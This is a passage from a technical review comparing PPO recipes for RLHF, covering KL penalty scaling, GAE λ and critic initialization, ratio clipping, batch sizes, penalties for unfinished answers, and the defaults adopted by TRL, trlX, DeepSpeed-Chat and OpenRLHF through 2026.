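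Huang and colleagues did not divide their scores by σ, but they published the standard deviations of their reward models' scores on validation data, so we can convert their β to the scale used by recipes that normalize. The last column shows how much drift a one-standard-deviation improvement in the score can offset.

| | Stated β | σ of the scores | β if σ were 1 | Drift offset by one σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
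| 2019 reproduction | 0.15 at the start | 1 | 0.15 | 7 |
| PPO-max | 0.05 | 1, before clipping | 0.05 | 20 |
| Summaries, 2.8B | 0.05 | 1.36 | 0.037 | 27 |
| Summaries, 1B | 0.05 | 1.66 | 0.030 | 33 |
| Summaries, 6.9B | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

These figures are approximate. The standard deviations for summaries come from text by many systems, and the policy's own summaries may vary less in score. PPO-max's β comes from the tests of the KL penalty, since the description of the final recipe gives no value. Xu and colleagues did not publish the spread of their scores, so their β can't be converted. Ahmadian and colleagues reported reward variances of 2.3 to 3.7 for their trained Llama dialogue models, or standard deviations of about 1.5 to 1.9. Their β of 0.10 would then be about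 0.05 to 0.07 on the common scale, close to PPO-max's.

On this common scale, PPO-max's penalty is 1.4 to 1.9 times as strong as the one in the summarization reproduction, and the strongest penalty in the table is 30 times the weakest. Part of this range comes from differences in answer length, because drift adds up over tokens. In the 2019 tasks, a drift of 7 over 24 tokens is about 0.3 per token, roughly the same rate as a drift of 100 would be in a 300-token chat answer. Llama 2-Chat's low β may therefore be less permissive than it looks.

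PPO-max divides reward scores by a running standard deviation, so the effective strength of a fixed KL coefficient β can change during training. If the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, a β of 0.05 would go from acting like 0.1 to acting like 0.05 in the original reward units. PPO-max also clips the normalized scores, so raising a score past the threshold can't offset any more drift from the reference model.

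### Is the KL penalty essential?

Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical for stable training, but Xu and colleagues removed it when training for chat and still achieved 93 percent of the full recipe's improvement over the SFT model.

Run length probably doesn't explain this. PPO-max's longest run lasted 10,000 steps, or 320,000 answers if a step is one update and 1.28 million if it is one round. Xu and colleagues made five passes over the chat prompts, which comes to about 850,000 answers per run if they used one prompt from each of HH-RLHF's roughly 170,000 comparisons.

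A more important difference is that Zheng and colleagues wanted training to stay stable throughout, while Xu and colleagues kept only the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. Choosing by reward protects against a collapse that lowers the reward. But in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the reward kept rising during the collapse, so this method could have selected a collapsed model.

The unpenalized model still scored 0.705 on a reward model not used in training, so it probably had not collapsed badly. This score is better evidence than early stopping alone that PPO can sometimes work without a penalty. But two reward models can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and the team did not report human or GPT-4 judgments of the unpenalized model.

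Both findings can be right, because the need for a penalty depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that a weak penalty hurt with a 13B reward model but not with a 70B one. Two of the 1B summarization runs collapsed even with β = 0.05. Meta used weaker penalties for its larger models, which fits this pattern, although it didn't explain the choice. The chat result doesn't justify the risk of dropping the penalty with an ordinary learned reward model.

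The recipes also differ in what the penalty controls. A fixed β sets how strongly drift is penalized and lets training determine how far the policy drifts. An adaptive controller instead adjusts β to reach a target amount of drift. If the spread of the reward scores doubles, the controller should end up with roughly twice the β, so differences in reward scale largely stop mattering. The drawback is that the controller lowers β whenever drift is below the target, which encourages the policy to drift further even if it was better where it was.

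The same β can also produce different amounts of drift with different algorithms. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO and RAFT drifted equally far from the reference model at β = 0.1, but at values from 0.25 to 1, RAFT drifted further and earned less reward.

A moving reference model weakens the penalty at any given β. If the policy drifts at a constant rate and each step sets the reference to 99 percent of its old weights plus 1 percent of the policy's, the reference ends up trailing the policy by about 99 steps. After 1,000 steps, the penalty applies to roughly a tenth as much drift as it would with a frozen reference.

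None of the five recipes includes a test comparing fixed and adaptive β. The evidence for a moving reference comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, where over-optimization is less of a risk. A frozen reference with a constant β remains the best-supported choice for chat, and Meta chose a constant β for each model size.

### How much does PPO rely on the critic?

The disagreements over λ and the critic are closely connected because, with λ below 1, a token's advantage depends mostly on the critic's predictions for the next few tokens. The table shows how much weight a prediction error at the last token has in the first token's advantage.

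| Length of answer | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| 53 tokens | 0.4% | 7% | 100% |
| 256 tokens | almost 0 | 0.0002% | 100% |

PPO-max uses λ = 0.9 for chat, so it needs a good critic, and pre-training the critic makes sense. Xu and colleagues use λ = 1, where errors in the critic cause no bias, so their critic can be weaker. The summarization reproduction uses λ = 0.95, but its answers have at most 53 tokens, so the final score still has some direct influence on the first token.

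The experiments on λ seem to conflict because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues found that λ = 1 gave noisier advantage estimates, while Ahmadian and colleagues found that it gave the highest reward. Noisier estimates can still produce a better policy, because noise tends to average out over thousands of tokens and bias does not. Both teams also found problems with λ = 0. Zheng and colleagues' tests of PPO-max don't show that 0.9 leads to a better policy than 1.

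A λ below 1 can still work with long answers. Ivison and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, used λ = 0.95 with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and outperformed DPO. It is still unknown whether 0.9 or 0.95 would match λ = 1 in a direct comparison with a well-trained critic.

The recipes conflict less over the critic's starting weights than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues cited earlier work in which starting the critic from the reward model improved the policy's first updates and reduced drift. Zheng and colleagues saw a difference at first, before the results converged. Both findings suggest that the starting weights matter mainly early in training.

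Starting from zero also made sense in the 2019 system because it normalized scores to an average of 0, so a critic that predicted 0 everywhere was about right on average before any training. A critic copied from the reward model can start much further off. At the first token of the summary that scored 0.65, it would have been wrong by about 5.5, compared with 0.65 for a prediction of 0. The copied model may still learn faster because its internal layers already help it judge summaries.

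Pre-training the critic can correct a poor start of either kind, though only Zheng and colleagues tested this. No other recipe provides evidence against it. Zheng and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to 3.3 times the policy's, so the critic could keep up as the policy changed, while Xu and colleagues set it to half the policy's. A slow critic should do less harm at λ = 1, which may be why both approaches worked.

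### Clipping, batch size and reuse

How much ratio clipping matters depends on how far the policy moves within a round. With Adam, an update usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of earlier updates in the round is a rough ceiling on how far a weight has moved when the last update begins. The last two columns are in millionths.

| | Answers per round | Answers per update | Updates per round | Learning rate | Movement before last update |
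|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia | 512 | 256 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-max | 128 | 32 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 512 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Summarization reproduction | 512 | 512 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2019 reproduction | 512 | 512 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Xu and colleagues | 512 | 128 | 4 | 10 | 30 |

The two studies that found clipping unimportant were PPO-max and *Back to Basics*, and in both the policy changed very little within a round. The recipes whose policies changed more all keep clipping, and none reported a run without it. The experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't show that clipping is unnecessary at a higher learning rate or with more updates per round.

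The ceiling is only a guide, because models differ in how much their behavior changes when the weights do. The two reproductions also lower the learning rate over time. OpenAI's 2019 code clipped only about 0.5 percent of ratios in an early test, even with a high learning rate. Clipping takes almost no extra compute when the program computes one ratio per token, so there is little reason to remove it.

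The recipes disagree on batch size partly because they use the term for two quantities. Xu and colleagues recommended a batch of 512, and Ivison and colleagues succeeded with 64. But Xu's team split its 512 answers into four minibatches, so each update used 128 answers, twice as many as Ivison's team used, not eight times as many. If Xu's team also split its small batches of 64 into four, those runs used only 16 answers per update, far fewer than any recipe in the table.

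Llama 2-Chat also used 64 answers per update, with the same learning rate as Ivison and colleagues and a tenth of Xu and colleagues' rate. Small batches can evidently work for chat if the learning rate is low. Hard programming problems, where successes are rare, remain the strongest reason to use a larger batch.

The recipes disagree more substantially about reusing answers. Both reproductions train on every answer four times, while Llama 2-Chat used each answer once. Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes destabilized training, but in PPO-max's most extreme test of old data, training became unsteady only near the end.

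Answer length or the critic's accuracy might explain the difference, but the cause is unknown because no team varied the number of passes while changing answer length or the learning rate. Finding the cause would be useful because sampling can take up most of the training time, so reusing samples safely would make PPO much faster. Until then, one pass is the safer choice for long chat answers.

### Answers that never end

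A reward model trained on complete answers can't reliably score answers cut off at the length limit, so both reproductions give these answers a score of −1. In the 2019 system, −1 was one standard deviation below the original model's average score. For the summarization reward models, whose scores have standard deviations of 1.36 to 1.91, −1 is only 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations below the average score of human summaries.

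The −10 penalty that Ivison and colleagues gave as an example is on yet another scale, so it isn't necessarily ten times as severe as a penalty of −1. A fixed penalty is hard to copy from one recipe to another without knowing the spread of the scores.

Anyone adding the rule to PPO-max would also need to apply it after clipping to keep its effect. Suppose scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the program normalizes them and clips at 0.3. A score of −1 inserted before these steps would become −2 after normalization and −0.3 after clipping, the same as many ordinary below-average answers. Inserted after clipping, it would stay at −1, more than three times as far below zero as the worst complete answer.

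Ahmadian and colleagues instead tried to prevent unfinished answers by removing prompts longer than 448 tokens for summarization and 348 for dialogue. If generation used the same 512-token limit as their supervised training, this left at least 64 tokens for each summary and 164 for each dialogue answer. The dialogue model with the longest answers averaged 104 tokens, so most answers probably fit. Filtering makes unfinished answers less common, but the program still has to score any that remain.

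When a Reddit post exceeded 512 tokens, Huang and colleagues cut its last paragraph rather than discard the post. They reserved a separate 53 tokens for the summary, so a long post couldn't reduce the space for it.

PPO-max and the recipe from Xu and colleagues have no stated rule for unfinished responses. This hardly matters for programming, because an unfinished program will usually fail its tests and score 0. For chat, the effect depends on how the reward model scores incomplete text. In the summarization reproduction, the summary that scored 0.65 would have scored −3.93 if it had stopped three tokens before the EOS token, and −1.83 if it had stopped two tokens before. Both scores are lower than the rule's −1, so the reward model alone would have given a larger penalty. But if the summary had stopped one token before, the policy would have received a positive score of 0.24 despite the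 missing EOS token.

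## Which choices became defaults in open training software?

Most people who train a chat model with PPO install a software library, change a few settings and leave the rest at their defaults. In 2023 the available libraries included TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat, and OpenRLHF came later. By 2026, TRL's PPO defaults came almost entirely from Huang and colleagues' summarization reproduction. TRL also included some of PPO-max's choices as options, but PPO was no longer one of its stable methods.

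### Settings inherited from OpenAI

TRL began as a PyTorch version of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 system and kept some of its settings as defaults. In Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation from around 2023, β starts at 0.2 and an adaptive controller steers the KL divergence toward 6 with a horizon of 10,000. The target and horizon match OpenAI's released code. Hugging Face's *ppo config*, a copy of a later version, sets the learning rate to 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the same unusual value as in the 2019 paper.

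OpenAI had chosen that KL target for 24-token continuations, so it is much stricter for longer chat answers.

Another early default in TRL was a minibatch size of one, apparently to save memory. TRL collected 256 answers per round and made four passes over them, which resulted in 1,024 updates per round. Recipes from research groups made between one and eight, so following them required changing the minibatch size.

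trlX, from the research group CarperAI, took its initial inspiration from TRL. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, used it to train models with up to 20 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. Human judges preferred the PPO dialogue models to SFT models of the same size at least 60 percent of the time.

They divided rewards by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean, then normalized the advantages. In the main text they write that scaling the rewards "significantly improves performance", but in the appendix they call the benefit a small boost, and they give no figures for either claim. Zheng and colleagues had seen little difference from reward scaling, so the evidence for it remains weak.

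Their KL penalty was also weak, with β at 0.005 in the text and 0.01 in the appendix. But they froze all but eight of the model's layers, which also limits drift. Havrilla and colleagues found that freezing layers sometimes made the KL penalty unnecessary. Someone who copied the low β but trained every layer would constrain the policy less.

trlX normalizes advantages by default but has no default values for β, λ, ε or the number of passes, according to its reference, *Configs*. Users can set these or load a ready-made PPO configuration.

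### DeepSpeed-Chat and InstructGPT

Microsoft's developers set out to copy InstructGPT's three training stages as closely as they could. In Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, the description of the pipeline gives no values for β, λ or ε. It does include two optional features that other projects often left out:

- an added loss on pretraining text, which PPO-max also uses
- an exponential moving average of the model's weights

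The second feature produces an averaged model for the final evaluation, which supports the view that InstructGPT averaged the policy's weights rather than the reference model's.

The example scripts were designed to be quick and cheap. They paired policies of 13 billion and 66 billion parameters with a reward model of only 350 million. In the 66-billion-parameter example, training the reward model took five minutes, while PPO took seven and a half hours. Yao and colleagues illustrated the result with a sample conversation, which isn't enough to tell whether such a small reward model is easy to exploit. Ivison and colleagues' later results with larger reward models suggest that it might be.

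### TRL adopts the summarization recipe

In November 2024, Hugging Face removed TRL's old PPO trainer and renamed its successor, PPOv2, to PPO (TRL 0.12.0 release notes, *Major and breaking changes*). The reason Hugging Face gave in the previous release was a consistent interface across TRL's trainers, not better results.

The new trainer did come from the March 2024 reproduction. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL 1.9.0 (2026), describes the implementation as based on that work, and most of the defaults are identical:

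| | Early TRL, about 2023 | trlX experiments, December 2023 | Summarization reproduction, March 2024 | TRL 1.9.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | Adaptive, starting at 0.2 | 0.005 or 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ε | 0.2 | Not listed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward whitening | No option listed | Scaling only | Optional | Off |
| Advantage normalization | No option listed | On | On | No option listed |
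| Critic | Extra output layer on the policy | Shares frozen layers with the policy | Copy of the reward model | Supplied by the user |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Missing EOS token | No option listed | Not listed | Score of −1 | No penalty |

TRL and the summarization reproduction both took their design from OpenAI's systems, and trlX drew on TRL. The table's agreement on λ = 0.95 and four passes is therefore weaker evidence for those settings than four independent searches would be, though the developers may have kept the values because they worked.

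TRL 1.9.0 also kept values that make sense only for the original task. By default, it samples 53 tokens per answer, the length Huang and colleagues chose for Reddit summaries with Pythia's tokenizer. At that setting, a chat model would rarely finish a detailed answer during training.

### Where TRL's defaults depart from the reproduction

TRL 1.9.0's defaults alone do not recreate the 2024 recipe. Huang and colleagues sampled 512 answers per round, while TRL defaults to eight per GPU, so a round on a single GPU would have one sixty-fourth as many.

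Adam's eps, the constant that explained much of the mismatch in the 2019 reproduction, also changed. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.00001, but TRL uses 0.00000001, the general default in Hugging Face's training software. At the first update, a weight with a gradient of 0.00001 moves about twice as far with TRL's value. No published test shows how this affects TRL's PPO results.

TRL's handling of unfinished answers differs too. The reproduction replaces the score of an answer without an EOS token with −1. TRL applies no penalty by default, though Hugging Face recommends one and sets it to 1 in the example commands. TRL subtracts this penalty from the reward model's score:

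| Reward model's score for an unfinished answer | −4 | 0.24 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, score replaced | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| TRL, penalty of 1 subtracted | −5 | −0.76 | 2 |

Subtracting the penalty stops the policy from gaining by leaving a bad answer unfinished, but an unfinished answer with a high enough score from the reward model can still earn a positive reward. A team whose reward model scores incomplete text highly would need a larger penalty.

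Hugging Face tested TRL's PPO trainer on Reddit summaries, using Huang and colleagues' 1B SFT and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the SFT model's. The command for this run applied the EOS penalty and cut answers off at the EOS token, neither of which TRL does by default. It also set 64 answers per GPU, which on eight GPUs gives the 512 used in the reproduction. The result therefore supports the recommended command more than the defaults.

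Hugging Face advises users to check that the total reward, after the KL penalty, keeps rising during training. A falling reward is a useful warning, but the reward also rose in Huang and colleagues' two failed 1B runs, so an increase can be misleading.

### OpenRLHF's options

OpenRLHF, a library for training on many GPUs, offers PPO and several methods that need no critic. Its *Common CLI Options* reference lists settings for λ, the starting KL coefficient, and the target and horizon of an adaptive controller, but not their default values.

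Some option names suggest what the software does by default. One option turns off division by the standard deviation when normalizing advantages, which implies that this division is normally on. Another moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where Zhang and Ba preferred it for long reasoning tasks.

OpenRLHF normalizes rewards only if the user turns on a separate option, which its *RL Training Guide* does in a sample command for running a reward model on its own server. The KL penalty coefficient (β) from an OpenRLHF run is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also reports whether this option was on.

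### What remains of PPO-max?

No library in this group adopted PPO-max as a complete recipe, but many of its parts are available:

| PPO-max choice | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Normalizing reward-model scores | Options in trlX and OpenRLHF |
| Clipping reward-model scores | A setting in trlX |
| KL penalty | On by default in TRL 1.9.0, with settings in trlX and OpenRLHF |
| Clipping the critic's loss | Default of 0.2 in TRL 1.9.0, and a setting in trlX |
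| Copying the critic from the reward model | Possible in TRL 1.9.0, where the user supplies the critic |
| Training the critic first | No option listed in trlX or TRL 1.9.0 |
| Added loss on pretraining text | Option in DeepSpeed-Chat |
| Limiting the size of each gradient | Default limit of 1 in TRL 1.9.0 |

Most of these choices are older than PPO-max, so their presence doesn't show that developers took them from Zheng and colleagues.

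Critic pre-training is more specific to PPO-max, and it takes extra work in TRL. A user could write a separate program to train the critic on the SFT model's answers, then pass the trained critic to the PPO trainer. OpenRLHF has separate learning-rate schedules for the policy and critic. A long warmup for the policy alone would let the critic learn while the policy barely changes, though this only approximates PPO-max's method.

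TRL 1.9.0 offers reward whitening but lists no option to normalize or clip the reward model's scores before the KL penalty. A user who wanted to follow PPO-max would have to rescale the scores inside the reward model.

### One update makes clipping irrelevant

The default for ε doesn't matter when the program takes only one gradient step on each batch of answers, as in Ivison and colleagues' recipe. Lambert notes in his book on RLHF that this makes PPO simpler. The ratio ρ is then 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect and PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient, Â · ∇log π. Clipping the critic's predictions has no effect either, because they still equal their old values. The KL penalty, the critic and λ still matter because they determine the advantage.

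A programmer can't simply replace the ratio with the number 1, because a constant has no gradient. The usual solution is to write it as

ρ = exp( log π − stop(log π) )

where stop() tells the software to treat the second term as a constant. The value is 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, as required. The program then doesn't need stored probabilities to compute the ratio.

The simplification depends on the number of updates per batch, not just the number of passes. One pass over a batch split into eight minibatches involves eight updates, and clipping can affect every update after the first.

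| | Minibatches | Passes | Updates per round | Updates that clipping can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early TRL defaults, about 2023 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| TRL 1.9.0 defaults, 2026 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| TRL 1.9.0 quick-start command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The quick-start command leaves the clipping range ε at 0.2, but any other value would give the same result. According to the *Config Explanation* for verl, another open library, version 0.4.1 makes one pass by default but uses minibatches of 256 answers, so clipping can matter when a round contains more answers than that.

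Making one update per round has a cost, because matching the number of updates in a four-pass run takes four times as many answers.

If a library generates answers with one program and trains with another, rounding errors like those in Hugging Face's RLOO tests can make the ratio differ from 1, even with one update.

### PPO's status in 2026

Hugging Face moved PPO into TRL's experimental section in late 2025. Code there can change or disappear in any release without warning, and Hugging Face tells users not to rely on it in production (*Experimental*).

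PPO was still experimental when Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on March 31, 2026. *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists the stable trainers as SFT, DPO, reward modeling, RLOO and GRPO. The developers decide which methods to make stable by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain, so PPO's experimental status doesn't mean that RLOO or GRPO trains better chat models.

TRL had about 3 million downloads a month at the time, compared with 3,600 for OpenRLHF. Those totals cover every method in each library, so they don't measure how many people trained with PPO or kept its defaults. OpenRLHF continued to offer PPO, but its developers were also adding alternatives. One was FlashREINFORCE, added in September 2026, which trains language-model agents with one answer per prompt and no critic.
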